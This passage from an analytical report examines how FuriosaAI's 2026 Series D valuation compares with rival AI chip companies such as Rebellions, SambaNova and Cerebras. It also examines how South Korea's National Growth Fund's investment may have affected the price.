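| SambaNova | June 2026 | $10 billion | $800 million to $1 billion | Unknown | Sought |
| SambaNova | 8 July 2026 | $11 billion | $1 billion | Unknown | Paid |
| DeepX (South Korea) | July 2026 | 2.85 trillion won (about $2 billion) | 300 to 350 billion won | 3.3 billion won ($2.3 million) in 2025 | Sought |
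| Cerebras | 13 October 2026 | About $32 billion | None | As above | Quoted on an exchange |

FuriosaAI had set its share price by 23 June 2026, before the last four prices became public, so those prices can't have influenced it. But SambaNova's may have helped FuriosaAI find buyers over the summer.

### What the American and Chinese prices measure

On 24 December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license the technology of Groq, an inference chip start-up, and hired its founder and other key employees. Alex Davis, whose firm had invested in Groq, told CNBC that the deal was worth $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). *Why Nvidia Struck a $20 Billion Megadeal with Groq*, by Ma, Kruppa and colleagues, gave about the same figure, citing a person involved in the deal. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* is more reliable and gives a lower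 total of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. The $3 billion difference may be pay for the employees Nvidia hired, which it would record separately, but that is a guess.

Nvidia bought none of Groq's shares, customer contracts or existing products, so the $17 billion is not a valuation of the company. In its accounts, Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion, based on the cost of recreating it. Most of the remaining $14.4 billion was for the workforce and future development of the technology.

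The $2.5 billion does not justify FuriosaAI's pre-money valuation of $2.28 billion, though the two figures are close. FuriosaAI designed two chips with the roughly $250 million it had raised before the Series D, so a competitor could probably recreate its technology for far less than $2 billion.

The deal was still encouraging for investors because it showed that a large company might pay billions for an inference team. By comparison, Meta had reportedly offered $800 million for all of FuriosaAI nine months earlier. But few companies could afford a deal like Nvidia's. Nvidia's net income for the year to January 2026 was $120.1 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Groq therefore cost it about seven weeks' profit.

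SambaNova's valuation changed the most. Investors valued it at more than $5 billion in 2021. In December 2025 Intel reportedly offered to buy the company for $1.6 billion including debt, about a third of the 2021 valuation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It is unclear whether Intel ever made a formal offer, according to a later SiliconANGLE article (2026). After the talks stalled, SambaNova sought $300 million to $500 million from other investors (Bloomberg, *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall*, 2026). It raised $350 million in February 2026.

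*SambaNova targets US$10B valuation as demand rises for cheaper AI inference* (Hess, 2026) reported on 25 June that the company was seeking up to $1 billion more. Two weeks later, SambaNova closed a $1 billion round at a post-money valuation of $11 billion, according to *AI chip startup SambaNova valued at $11 billion* (Rooprai, 2026). The pre-money valuation was therefore $10 billion, and the $10 billion target reported in June was probably also a pre-money figure.

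That is about six times what Intel reportedly offered seven months earlier. The offer was a poor measure of SambaNova's market value, though, because Lip-Bu Tan was Intel's chief executive and SambaNova's chairman, and SambaNova needed money. SambaNova had also launched a new chip, the SN50, in February. It says the SN50 has more than three times the throughput of Nvidia's B200, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round* (2026). The B200 is a much stronger chip than the card FuriosaAI chose for its comparison.

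Cerebras shows most clearly how quickly investors' opinion of an AI chip maker can change. It went public at $185 a share and closed its first day of trading, 14 May 2026, at $311.07, for a market value of $67 billion (Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026)). By 13 October the shares were trading at $149.09 (Wilder (2026), *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Shares Up 1.7%*), 52% below the first day's close and 19% below the offer price. If the number of shares hadn't changed, the company was then worth about $32 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reported a 17% jump in November, after FuriosaAI's round had closed.

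Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company, is the weakest comparison. Its shares more than tripled in the six months after it listed in Hong Kong. *Iluvatar CoreX seeks to raise $850m* (Dina, 2026) attributes the rise to American export controls, which keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and leave local makers with a captive market. FuriosaAI has no such protection, since Korean companies can buy Nvidia's chips. Iluvatar also had much larger sales than FuriosaAI. Its revenue nearly tripled to $141 million in the first half of 2026, and it made a profit, according to *Iluvatar CoreX turns demand into profit* (Peddie, 2026).

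### How a rival's price enters a negotiation

Founders and investors in a funding round both use other deals to argue for a valuation. Founders cite the highest price they can find, investors cite the lowest, and each side has to explain why its example is comparable.

Rivals' prices also affect what investors will pay for FuriosaAI and what it will accept. An investor who wants a stake in a Korean inference chip company can buy shares in Rebellions if FuriosaAI asks too much. FuriosaAI can turn down a low offer if it knows that investors recently paid more for a similar company.

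Late-stage investors also consider the price they might sell at. FuriosaAI is aiming to list in the second half of 2028, according to 박. Suppose an investor wants a return of 30% a year for two years and expects the listed company to be worth $4 billion. Ignoring any shares sold in between, that investor can value the company at up to $2.4 billion today. If a successful listing by Cerebras makes $6 billion seem realistic, the limit rises to almost $3.6 billion without any change in FuriosaAI itself.

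### Applying Rebellions' ratio to FuriosaAI

The most common way to value a company against a rival is to multiply its revenue by the rival's ratio of value to revenue. Rebellions was worth 3.4 trillion won in March 2026 and had revenue of 32 billion won in 2025, a ratio of 106. Multiplying FuriosaAI's revenue of 5.74 billion won by 106 gives a valuation of about 610 billion won, or $460 million at October's exchange rate. That is well below its July 2025 valuation and a fifth of the valuation Series D investors agreed to before adding their money.

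Other companies' ratios give very different answers.

| Ratio taken from | Value divided by 2025 revenue | Implied valuation of FuriosaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, 13 October 2026 | 63 | 360 billion won |
| Rebellions, March 2026 | 106 | 610 billion won |
| Cerebras, first day of trading | 131 | 750 billion won |
| DeepX, July 2026 | 864 | 5 trillion won |

The highest result is about fourteen times the lowest, so the method can support very different prices. Part of the problem is that when revenue is small, the timing of a single order can change it greatly. If FuriosaAI had delivered 500 more cards in December 2025 at an assumed $10,000 each, its revenue for the year would have more than doubled. At Rebellions' ratio, that $5 million order would have added $530 million to the valuation, far more than a sensible investor would pay for a delivery in December instead of January.

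FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue also came before mass production of RNGD, and in March 2026 Rebellions was still preparing to mass-produce its own second-generation chip, Rebel100.

The valuations of the three Korean companies are much closer together than their revenues. Rebellions had almost ten times DeepX's revenue but was valued only about 20% higher. Investors seem to have valued Korean AI chip companies with a product in or near mass production at roughly 3 trillion won each, and to have given little weight to sales.

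The gap between those valuations and sales worried some people in Korea. ETNews' editorial *AI반도체 3총사, 늦더라도 크게 가야* (2026) warned in July that stock market investors might not accept the private valuations if the companies listed too early. It put Rebellions at 3.4 trillion won and FuriosaAI at about 3 trillion, but 박's news story in ETNews the same day reversed the two figures. The editorial's figures are almost certainly right, because WOWTALE's *Rebellions Raises $424M in Pre-IPO Round* (2026) gave 3.4 trillion won for Rebellions in March.

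### The demand behind the prices

A company pays for training before its model earns anything, but inference costs grow with every request. Inference takes a larger share of spending as more people use AI models and as software agents make many requests to finish one task. Hess linked SambaNova's higher valuation to this growth. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Licenses Groq AI Inference Technology in $20B Deal* (2025) similarly explained Nvidia's interest in Groq.

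OpenAI's January 2026 contract with Cerebras is the best evidence that buyers will pay for specialised inference hardware. It covers 750 megawatts of inference capacity and was worth more than $10 billion at signing, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras raises $5.55bn in the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake*. OpenAI can expand it to 2 gigawatts by 2030. All the RNGD cards that FuriosaAI plans to make in 2027 would draw about 15 megawatts, a fiftieth of the contract's initial capacity.

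Nvidia's sales also show how fast demand was growing, although its revenue figures don't separate training from inference. Its data centre revenue rose 68% to $193.7 billion in the year to January 2026. In August, after FuriosaAI had set its price, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier.

Ma and Patterson cite projections that sales of inference chips will grow to between four and six times today's level in five to eight years, or by 19% to 43% a year. That growth alone can't justify tripling a share price in a year. Investors who paid three times as much per share for FuriosaAI must also have expected it to win a larger share of the market, or thought it less likely to fail.

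#### Limits on power

OpenAI and Cerebras measured their contract in megawatts because power limits how much computing a data centre can hold. Nvidia has had to help with this problem too. The Energy Mag reports that it gave young data centre companies $3.5 billion in guarantees for land, power and buildings.

If a site can't get more electricity, its operator can sell more tokens only by producing more per watt. RNGD's most credible advantage over a comparable Nvidia card is 1.3 to 1.5 times the throughput per watt. An operator with enough demand to use the site's full capacity could therefore sell 30 to 50% more tokens and afford to pay more for the chips.

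But FuriosaAI's rivals make the same promise. Rebellions (2026) advertises hardware that works within the power limits of existing data centres, and SambaNova's servers use ordinary air cooling. A shortage of power therefore makes all these companies more valuable without giving investors much reason to prefer FuriosaAI.

#### The wish for another supplier

Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the quarter it reported in August, so making its products cost a quarter of what customers paid. That gives customers a reason to look for something cheaper. Testing an alternative also gives them bargaining power, even if they keep buying most of their chips from Nvidia.

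JPMorgan Chase is the kind of customer FuriosaAI wants. The bank announced in July that it would use SambaNova's chips for inference in its own data centres. It also invested in SambaNova's round, so it has a financial interest in the chips' success, much as LG does with RNGD.

### How much room Nvidia leaves

Nvidia could respond to these companies by cutting its prices. A 25% cut on all its products would cancel RNGD's cost advantage at the low end of Paik's estimate, but would lower Nvidia's gross margin only from 75% to about 67%.

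Nvidia also spent more than $70 billion on corporate deals in its last fiscal year, including shares in partners and customers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). That is about 24 times FuriosaAI's Series D valuation. Bloomberg noted criticism of "circular" deals, in which Nvidia invests in customers such as OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. A customer with Nvidia as a shareholder may be slower to switch to another chip maker, although OpenAI still signed with Cerebras.

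More customers are also buying Nvidia's networking equipment, and revenue from it rose 142% to $31.4 billion in the year to January 2026. A data centre built around Nvidia's links and software is harder to change than one that just contains its chips. SiliconANGLE's February report on SambaNova and Intel quoted a similar view, that even if their system is competitive, the biggest challenge will be persuading companies to use it instead of Nvidia's GPUs.

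FuriosaAI's valuation doesn't require it to replace Nvidia, though these are good reasons to doubt that any start-up will. Selling all 40,000 cards in 2027 at $10,000 each would bring in $400 million, or 0.2% of Nvidia's latest annual data centre revenue. Nvidia would lose far more by cutting its prices generally than by letting FuriosaAI make those sales.

Nvidia is a greater threat to companies with higher valuations, such as Cerebras, because they need to win a much larger share of the market. The threat to FuriosaAI would grow if the third-generation chip succeeded.

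### Whether the market lifted every company

If a general rise in the price of AI chip companies explains FuriosaAI's new valuation, Rebellions' valuation should have risen about as much over the same period. Rebellions is the best comparison because it is also a Korean company that designs inference chips, and it also raised money twice.

| | FuriosaAI | Rebellions |
|---|---|---|
| Post-money valuation in 2025 | 1 trillion won (July) | About 1.96 trillion won (September) |
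| Pre-money valuation in 2026 | About 3 trillion won (June) | About 2.76 trillion won (March) |
| Step-up | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Post-money valuation in 2026 | 3.8 trillion won | 3.4 trillion won |

The 2025 figure for Rebellions is its $1.4 billion valuation converted at about 1,400 won to the dollar. The comparison also assumes that Rebellions' 3.4 trillion won valuation includes the new money, which is the more natural reading of the announcements. If it doesn't, its step-up was 1.7 times, still far below FuriosaAI's.

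FuriosaAI's gain covers eleven months, while Rebellions' covers only six. At Rebellions' pace, FuriosaAI's share price would have reached about 1.8 times its starting level in eleven months, and it would still have needed to rise by roughly another two thirds to reach the Series D price. Even the 1.8 may overstate the effect of the wider market, because Rebellions also made progress of its own in those six months.

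FuriosaAI's valuation rose by a larger factor than Rebellions' mainly because it started lower. In 2025 FuriosaAI was worth about half as much as Rebellions, and in June 2026 its pre-money valuation was about 9% higher than the one Rebellions had received in March. FuriosaAI's step-up of 3 is the product of 1.96 (the gap to Rebellions' 2025 valuation), 1.41 (Rebellions' rise since then) and 1.09 (FuriosaAI's lead in 2026).

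Catching up was the largest part of the increase. Some of it probably corrected the low price of the bridge round, and some reflects FuriosaAI's progress, since RNGD had been in mass production for five months by June while Rebellions still had to increase output of Rebel100. The valuations alone don't show how much each contributed.

FuriosaAI's $2.9 billion post-money valuation is 24% above the $2.34 billion that Rebellions announced, but only 12% above it in won. The gap is larger in dollars because the won rose against the dollar between March and October, and FuriosaAI converted its valuation to dollars later than Rebellions did.

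SambaNova's valuation rose much faster than FuriosaAI's, while Cerebras lost half its market value between May and October. An ETNews editorial described growing fear of an AI bubble in July and said investors wanted stricter proof that big technology companies' spending would pay off. FuriosaAI nevertheless kept its June share price until the round closed in October.

Rebellions' March valuation of 3.4 trillion won probably influenced FuriosaAI's negotiations more than any of the others. It was recent and in won, and the National Growth Fund had invested at that valuation. Officials who had just accepted it would have found it hard to argue that FuriosaAI, a rival already in mass production, was still worth only 1 trillion won.

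## The South Korean state fund's decision to invest

The National Growth Fund approved an investment in FuriosaAI on 28 May 2026, about two months after Rebellions' round and less than four weeks before FuriosaAI set its share price. The fund later became the largest investor in the Series D. If it cared less about profit than other investors, it may have helped push the price up.

### How the fund works

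The South Korean government launched the fund in December 2025 to put 150 trillion won (about $102 billion) into AI, chips and other advanced industries over five years. Half is to come from private companies, banks and individuals, and half from the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund, which Korea Development Bank manages and which raises money through government-guaranteed bonds. The plan sets aside only 15 trillion won for buying shares in companies directly, according to *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025) by the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's financial regulator, which oversees the fund. Another 35 trillion won is for buying shares through other funds, 50 trillion for infrastructure and 50 trillion for cheap loans. In July 2026 the government decided to enlarge the fund to 200 trillion won, about $140 billion (박 and 김 (2026),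 in *국민성장펀드 50조 늘려 200조*).

The government also contributes budget money that absorbs losses before other investors do. The Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025) set the contribution at 1 trillion won for 2026 and said it should encourage private investment. In a 600 billion won fund for the general public, for example, investors keep their full principal even if the fund loses 20%, according to Financial News' *Even with a 20% Loss, Principal Is Guaranteed* (2026). This protection may not cover FuriosaAI's private investors. If they hold the same preferred shares as the state, both lose the same proportion when the shares fall.

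Earlier state programmes gave public money to private fund managers, who looked for safe and fairly quick returns. Kim Ki-tae, the FSC official who designed the National Growth Fund, said in The Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund* that those managers had invested an average of only 5 to 6 billion won at a time. FuriosaAI got 14 billion won from such a programme in 2021. The new fund can buy stakes of several hundred billion won, and part of its money is for investments of ten years or more.

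An investment review committee of industry experts, financial specialists and Korea Development Bank officials first assesses each investment. If the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund is contributing, a fund management committee then makes the final decision, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't, private sector launch joint $102 billion fund* (2025). The fund's secretariat, which handles administrative work, is also at Korea Development Bank.

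The bank therefore had several roles in the FuriosaAI decision. It was not a neutral judge of the price, even if its officials stayed out of the discussion, because it already owned shares from the early rounds and from July 2025. A higher Series D price would raise the value of those shares.

### From the first visits to the approval

FuriosaAI had attracted political attention before the fund existed. Lee Jae-myung visited the company in April 2025, while running for president, and praised it as a source of hope for Korean AI. He had been president for almost a year when the fund approved the investment.

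By 21 April 2026, private investors in Korea had shown interest in investing about 400 billion won in FuriosaAI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *300 Billion to Be Injected*. People in the financial sector expected the National Growth Fund and Korea Development Bank to add around 300 billion won. The fund's rule was to invest only in companies that had already secured enough private money.

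Lee Eog-weon, chairman of the FSC, visited FuriosaAI on 12 May, while the fund was still considering the investment. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Okwon Visits FuriosaAI*, he argued that Korea relied too heavily on foreign GPUs and AI models and that AI companies needed "patient capital", meaning money from investors willing to wait years for a return. At the same meeting, FuriosaAI said it planned to raise several hundred billion won to mass-produce RNGD and develop its third-generation chip.

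The investment review committee approved the investment sixteen days later. The aims were to develop next-generation chips that use HBM4 memory and to build up the domestic AI chip industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI*. An FSC official said that the money would help FuriosaAI through the difficult stage of full-scale production and that the company could become a global leader. According to Digital Today's *National Growth Fund bets 800 billion won on FuriosaAI*, the committee noted that FuriosaAI did not yet have large sales and wanted to keep the company from running short of money before those sales arrived.

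The officials publicly justified the investment by what it would do for the company and the country. None of their reasons concerns the share price or the expected return, though the committee presumably looked at both.

### What the 800 billion won consisted of

FuriosaAI planned to raise 800 billion won (about $530 million at the time) in total. The Advanced Strategic Industries Fund would provide 370 billion won ($250 million) and Korea Development Bank 30 billion ($20 million). FuriosaAI was still raising the other 400 billion from private investors such as NAVER, Korea Investment Partners, Woori Financial Group and Hanwha Asset Management. Digital Today also listed KDB Capital, which belongs to the state-owned Korea Development Bank, among the private investors.

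The state's part of the planned round had grown from about 300 billion won in the April estimates to 400 billion, while the private part was still 400 billion.

The misleading headlines weren't entirely the newspapers' fault, because the FSC official also spoke of approving a direct investment of about 800 billion won. The government counts private money as part of the National Growth Fund, since private investors are supposed to supply half of it. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Chairman visits Furiosa AI headquarters* (2026) said the fund had approved 2 trillion won for AI between January and April. The total reaches 2 trillion won only if it includes the entire Rebellions and Upstage rounds (640 and 560 billion won), 400 billion won for a national computing centre and a 400 billion won loan to NAVER.

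Some press reports gave confusing figures. Financial News wrote that 370 billion won would come from the strategic fund, that the state would "also" inject 400 billion in policy financing, and that private investors would supply another 400 billion. The policy financing must already include the 370 billion, so the total is 800 billion won, not the 1.17 trillion that the wording implies. Newsway, a Korean news site, listed investments of 800 billion won in FuriosaAI, 560 billion in Upstage and 250 billion in Rebellions. The first two figures are whole rounds, but the third is only the strategic fund's part, which makes it look as if Rebellions received far less support than it did.

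On 30 November, 박 wrote in the newspaper Edaily that the strategic fund had approved a combined 620 billion won for FuriosaAI and Rebellions, which confirms the earlier breakdown of 370 billion and 250 billion won.

### How Rebellions and Upstage compare

Rebellions was the first company in which the National Growth Fund bought shares directly, and Upstage was the second. The fund approved the Upstage investment on 30 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 560 Billion Won in 'Sovereign AI' Firm Upstage*.

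| | Rebellions | Upstage | FuriosaAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Strategic Industries Fund | 250 billion won ($170 million) | 100 billion won ($68 million) | 370 billion won ($250 million) |
| Korea Development Bank | Unknown | 30 billion won | 30 billion won |
| Other investors | 390 billion won, including any from the bank | 430 billion won | 400 billion won planned |
| Whole round | 640 billion won | 560 billion won | 800 billion won planned |
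| Strategic fund's part of the round | 39% | 18% | 46% |

The headlines about Upstage were even more misleading. The Korea Times' *Gov't to inject $380.6 mil. into Korean AI startup Upstage* (2026) gave the size of the whole round, but the strategic fund and Korea Development Bank together supplied only about $88 million. *Korea's National Growth Fund Bets KRW 560 Billion on AI Startup Upstage* (Choo, 2026) named SK Networks and Mirae Asset among the private investors who supplied the rest.

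The state bought redeemable convertible preferred shares in Rebellions, and FuriosaAI offered the same type in its Series D. The state's 250 billion won bought about 7% of Rebellions at a post-money valuation of 3.4 trillion won. The planned 370 billion won would buy almost 10% of FuriosaAI at a valuation of 3.8 trillion won.

A financial industry source told The Asia Business Daily in April that Rebellions had come first largely because its round closed earlier, not because its technology was better. This suggests the fund joins rounds that companies have already arranged with private investors. The fund probably has less influence over the price than its size implies, because the company and the private investors already have at least a rough price in mind when it commits.

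The fund's investment also can't explain why FuriosaAI's share price rose so much more than Rebellions', since the fund invested in both companies. At most, state money may have helped bring them to similar valuations.

### Why state money might have raised the price

The state could have raised the price without paying more per share than other investors. Suppose private investors would buy 400 billion won of shares at a pre-money valuation of 3 trillion won, but would buy 800 billion won only if FuriosaAI cut the valuation to 2 trillion (an invented figure). If the state buys the second 400 billion on the same terms as the private investors, the valuation stays at 3 trillion, 50% higher than in an equally large private round. But without the state, FuriosaAI might have sold fewer shares at the same price. In that case, the state's investment made the round bigger but did not raise the price.

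The fund's officials had little incentive to hold out for a lower price. Kim said he had designed the fund so that it wouldn't be tied to short-term profit. It also had a target of approving 30 trillion won in 2026, and had reached 28.3 trillion by late November (도 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*), up from 12.5 trillion at the end of May. That target made it hard for officials to turn down a large investment over its price.

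The government has also made it easier for banks to invest alongside the fund. The FSC cut the risk weight on stakes in qualifying policy funds from 400% to 100%, so a bank must set aside only a quarter as much of its own capital for the same stake. It also reduced financial institutions' liability if such investments go wrong. If any of the private investors in FuriosaAI benefited from these rules, their willingness to pay is weaker evidence of what the shares were worth.

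Concerns about inflated valuations predate the decision to invest in FuriosaAI. In February 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *Concentration of Investment in a Few Companies May Inflate Valuations* reported recommendations that the government adjust the flow of public money gradually and judge the fund by long-term results. It also reported a warning that a surge of public money could make venture capital firms more careless.

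The state could still profit from buying at a high price. Officials hope the fund's direct investments will produce companies worth more than 10 trillion won. If FuriosaAI reached 10 trillion won, shares bought at a valuation of 3.8 trillion would be worth about 2.6 times as much, before any dilution.

### Why private investors might pay more beside the state

State money can also make a company more valuable to all its investors. FuriosaAI has to pay for RNGD production now and for a new chip that won't earn anything until 2028 at the earliest. As an invented example, suppose the chance that it runs out of money before then is 30% without the state's investment and 15% with it, and that its shares would be worthless if it did. The investment would raise its chance of survival from 70% to 85%, making the shares worth about 21% more. They would gain this value even if the state's reviewers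 knew nothing about chips.

The review itself may also reassure investors, especially foreign ones who can't easily check a Korean start-up's claims. The Asia Business Daily's *Growth Momentum Fueled by the National Growth Fund*, an interview about Rebellions, called this "K-Certification" and said it helped attract foreign capital. That is plausible, but it doesn't show the foreign investors paid a higher price.

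The timing suggests that reassurance from the state fund played only a limited part in Korean investors' decisions. FuriosaAI had found 400 billion won of demand from them by April, before the review committee had approved anything, although they could have guessed that approval was likely because the fund had just invested in Rebellions.

The fund's approval would also mean more if it sometimes rejected proposals. By October 2026, its fund management committee had approved all 30 investments put before it, according to *국민성장펀드 투자심의 공정성 논란* (박, 2026). Some selection must happen earlier, because companies, ministries and local governments had proposed more than 100 projects worth 153 trillion won by the fund's launch, though many of those may still be awaiting review.

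### The critics and the government's reply

Members of the National Assembly questioned Lee Eog-weon about the fund on 8 October, three weeks before FuriosaAI announced its Series D. Park Jun-tae, of the opposition People Power Party, said the fund management committee had in effect only ratified decisions already made. He also complained that members who had to leave a discussion over a conflict of interest could still influence colleagues at lunches and dinners around the meetings.

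On FuriosaAI, Park alleged favouritism because the government had committed 370 billion won before the company had confirmed all its private money. Lee replied that most of the private money was in place (박 (2026), in *국민성장펀드 심사ㆍ특혜 의혹 도마*). Both descriptions fit reports at the time. FuriosaAI had found 400 billion won of investor demand by April, but this did not mean investors had signed contracts, and the company was still raising the private half when the committee approved the investment.

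Lee also said that some members of the review committee had objected to the investment, not the committee as a whole. Song Eon-seok, another People Power Party member, asked for documents showing how the fund had dealt with objections to the FuriosaAI and Upstage investments.

Park pointed to the losses of an earlier state-backed fund for the public. Eight of the 17 sub-funds that had been wound up had lost money. Their losses totaled about 20.5 billion won, of which the state covered 13.9 billion. These sums are small compared with the FuriosaAI investment, but they show how much of a loss can fall on the state when it takes losses first.

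When the fund was launched, Kim Sang-bong, an economist at Hansung University, worried that weak companies would use its cheap loans to refinance old debts. He called for stricter selection and, unlike critics who wanted the fund to buy fewer shares, more direct investment. The fund is investing directly in FuriosaAI, but it is hard to say whether the selection was strict enough to meet his demand because questions about the objections remain unanswered.

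Concern about valuations continued after the Series D closed. 박 reported in Edaily that FuriosaAI and Rebellions accounted for 40.4% of the strategic fund's direct investment approvals in 2026, and that people were starting to doubt whether the companies' valuations could keep rising. The government plans to provide 40 trillion won through the National Growth Fund in 2027, and Edaily's *내년 40조 푸는 국민성장펀드* (2026) described growing calls to settle the fund's investment principles first.

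### What would show whether the state raised the price

The documents Song requested would be the most direct evidence. If the dissenting reviewers thought the shares were too expensive and the fund went ahead for industrial reasons, it knowingly accepted a high price. If they doubted the technology or the sales plan, their objections would be less relevant to the price.

Knowing the valuation that private investors had in mind in April would also help. If it was already about 3 trillion won, the approval in May did not raise it, although the expectation of state money might have. If it was much lower and rose once the fund was committed, the state probably affected the price. It would still be unclear whether private investors accepted the increase because the company had become safer or because they expected the state to keep supporting the valuation.

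Later prices will be harder to interpret, because a poor stock market listing could reflect a general fall in chip shares, as Cerebras' did, or a disappointing new chip. A better test would compare several Korean chip companies with and without state investors, allowing for differences in sales and products. If the state-backed companies lost more of their value once they had to sell shares without the fund's help, the fund probably inflated their prices.

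## The Series D of October 2026: who paid and how the price rose

FuriosaAI had been seeking Series D money for four months when the National Growth Fund approved its investment. In January 2026 the company appointed Morgan Stanley and Mirae Asset Securities, a Korean investment bank, as advisers and sought to raise $300 million to $500 million. BusinessWorld (2026) carried the Bloomberg report on the plan, which cited unnamed people familiar with it. Among other chip makers, Groq had raised $750 million in 2025, Etched, another start-up, had raised $500 million, and Cerebras wanted $1 billion at a valuation of $22 billion.

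### From a $500 million target to $620 million

Morgan Stanley sought foreign investors and Mirae Asset sought investors in Korea, according to KoreaTechDesk. A FuriosaAI spokesperson said most existing shareholders were financial investors, and the company was also talking to strategic investors in the United States, Asia and the Middle East. A strategic investor is usually a company that wants something for its own business as well as a return on its money.

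The Korean part of the round moved faster. By 21 April FuriosaAI had found about 400 billion won of investor demand in Korea and was starting to close the round, The Asia Business Daily reported. In May the planned raise grew to 800 billion won, with half to come from the state. By 23 June the company had set the share price at 1,699,449 won.

Investors were then supposed to pay by early August, according to 박, but FuriosaAI did not announce the close until 28 October. The foreign investors may have caused the delay. Digital Today's May list of expected private investors named five Korean ones but described the rest only as "overseas investors", so FuriosaAI may still have been negotiating with them.

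The round raised 820 billion won, only 20 billion won more than the 800 billion won planned in May. The top of the January target range was $500 million, or about 740 billion won at the time, and the round beat that by 11% in won and 24% in dollars. 전 wrote that the final amount was well above the original target, which is true only of the January target.

The state-owned Export-Import Bank of Korea invested the same amount, 20 billion won. The match may be a coincidence, since all these figures are rounded, but it suggests that the rest of the round raised almost exactly the planned amount. The bank could not have bought the shares a year earlier. TXF's *Kexim invests KRW20bn in FuriosaAI* (2026) reports that a revised law, which took full effect on 24 November, made the investment possible. FuriosaAI was the first start-up in which the bank invested directly.

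### Where the money came from

The press release in Design & Reuse gives most of the amounts in dollars. The table below converts the rest at 1,323 won to the dollar, the rate that the company's totals imply. The last row is the amount left after subtracting the other rows from the total.

| Investor | Won | Dollars | Part of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund | 370 billion | $280 million | 45% |
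| Foreign investors | About 145 billion | $110 million | 18% |
| Existing shareholders except Korea Development Bank | About 140 billion | $103 million | 17% |
| UAMCO | About 40 billion | $30 million | 5% |
| Korea Development Bank | About 30 billion | $22 million | 4% |
| Export-Import Bank of Korea | 20 billion | About $15 million | 2% |
| Hanwha Asset Management and others | About 75 billion | About $60 million | 9% |

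전 includes Korea Development Bank among the existing shareholders who together invested 170 billion won, so the bank's $22 million is part of the $125 million from existing shareholders. The release is ambiguous because it says the bank invested "an additional $22 million", which could mean money on top of the $125 million.

NAVER first invested in FuriosaAI through its Korean start-up fund, but this time it used NAVER Ventures, which is based in Silicon Valley. FuriosaAI may therefore have counted NAVER Ventures as both an existing shareholder and a foreign investor. If so, the last row of the table should be larger.

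Private Korean investors supplied less than the April reports suggested. Without the foreign money and the three state institutions' contributions, the round comes to about 255 billion won, compared with the 400 billion won of Korean demand reported in April. Some investors may have dropped out, or FuriosaAI may have given part of their allocation to foreign investors, whom it had wanted from the start. The April figure may also have included Korea Development Bank. Korea Investment Partners and Woori Financial Group were on the May list but are not named in 전's account of the close, although either could be among the unnamed investors.

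The Series D shares make up 21.6% of FuriosaAI, if every share counts equally. Existing shareholders bought about a fifth of them, so the new investors own about 17% of the company. The National Growth Fund owns 9.7% and the foreign investors 3.8%.

### Who led the round

FuriosaAI calls the National Growth Fund the round's largest investor, and 전 says the fund led the round. KoreaTechDesk had earlier said Morgan Stanley and Mirae Asset were leading it, but they were advisers paid to find investors.

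A lead investor normally negotiates the price for the others and usually invests the most, so people often call the largest investor the lead. The fund led by size, since it invested more than twice as much as all the foreign investors together.

There is much less reason to think the fund negotiated the price, since industry officials were already discussing a valuation of about 3 trillion won in January. FuriosaAI also credits the fund with "helping accelerate the round's momentum", which would be a modest description of an investor that had set the terms. Most likely FuriosaAI and its advisers proposed the price, the first large Korean investors accepted it, and the fund joined on the same terms.

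Infinitum, an American firm, was the largest foreign investor. Its exact contribution is unknown, but if the six foreign investors that FuriosaAI named were the only ones, Infinitum put in at least $18 million, their average. It can't have negotiated for the whole round unless it contributed a very large share of the $110 million from foreign investors.

### How much of the money was the state's

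The National Growth Fund alone supplied 45% of the round. Adding Korea Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank brings the total to 420 billion won ($317 million), or 51%. This is the most sensible figure for the state's share, since the government controls all three. It is a minimum, because KDB Capital, a subsidiary of Korea Development Bank, invested an unpublished amount as an existing shareholder.

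UAMCO is a borderline case. Korean banks set it up to buy bad loans, and state-controlled banks are among its owners. Including it would raise the state-linked share of the round to 56%.

In the July 2025 bridge round, by comparison, Korea Development Bank, Industrial Bank of Korea and two of its affiliates supplied 30% of the money. If the state-linked institutions have sold no shares since, they hold about 15% of FuriosaAI from these two rounds, not counting Korea Development Bank's shares from earlier rounds.

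Without the three state institutions, the round would have raised 400 billion won ($303 million), just above the bottom of the $300 million to $500 million range FuriosaAI was aiming for in January. So the company could probably have closed a smaller round with private money alone, and the state's main effect may have been to double the size of the round.

The weakness of this argument is that the private investors knew the state would invest too. Some might have declined to invest, or asked for a lower price, if they had expected FuriosaAI to have half as much cash.

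### What the other investors knew

An investor's decision to buy is better evidence that the price is fair if the investor understands the business and has no other reason to pay a high price. Few investors in this round meet both conditions.

#### Foreign investors

The foreign investors have no Korean industrial policy to serve, so their $110 million is the most independent part of the round. According to 전, Infinitum led a large investment in Groq, the inference chip company whose technology and staff Nvidia later took on for $17 billion. That experience should make Infinitum a better judge of FuriosaAI than most investors.

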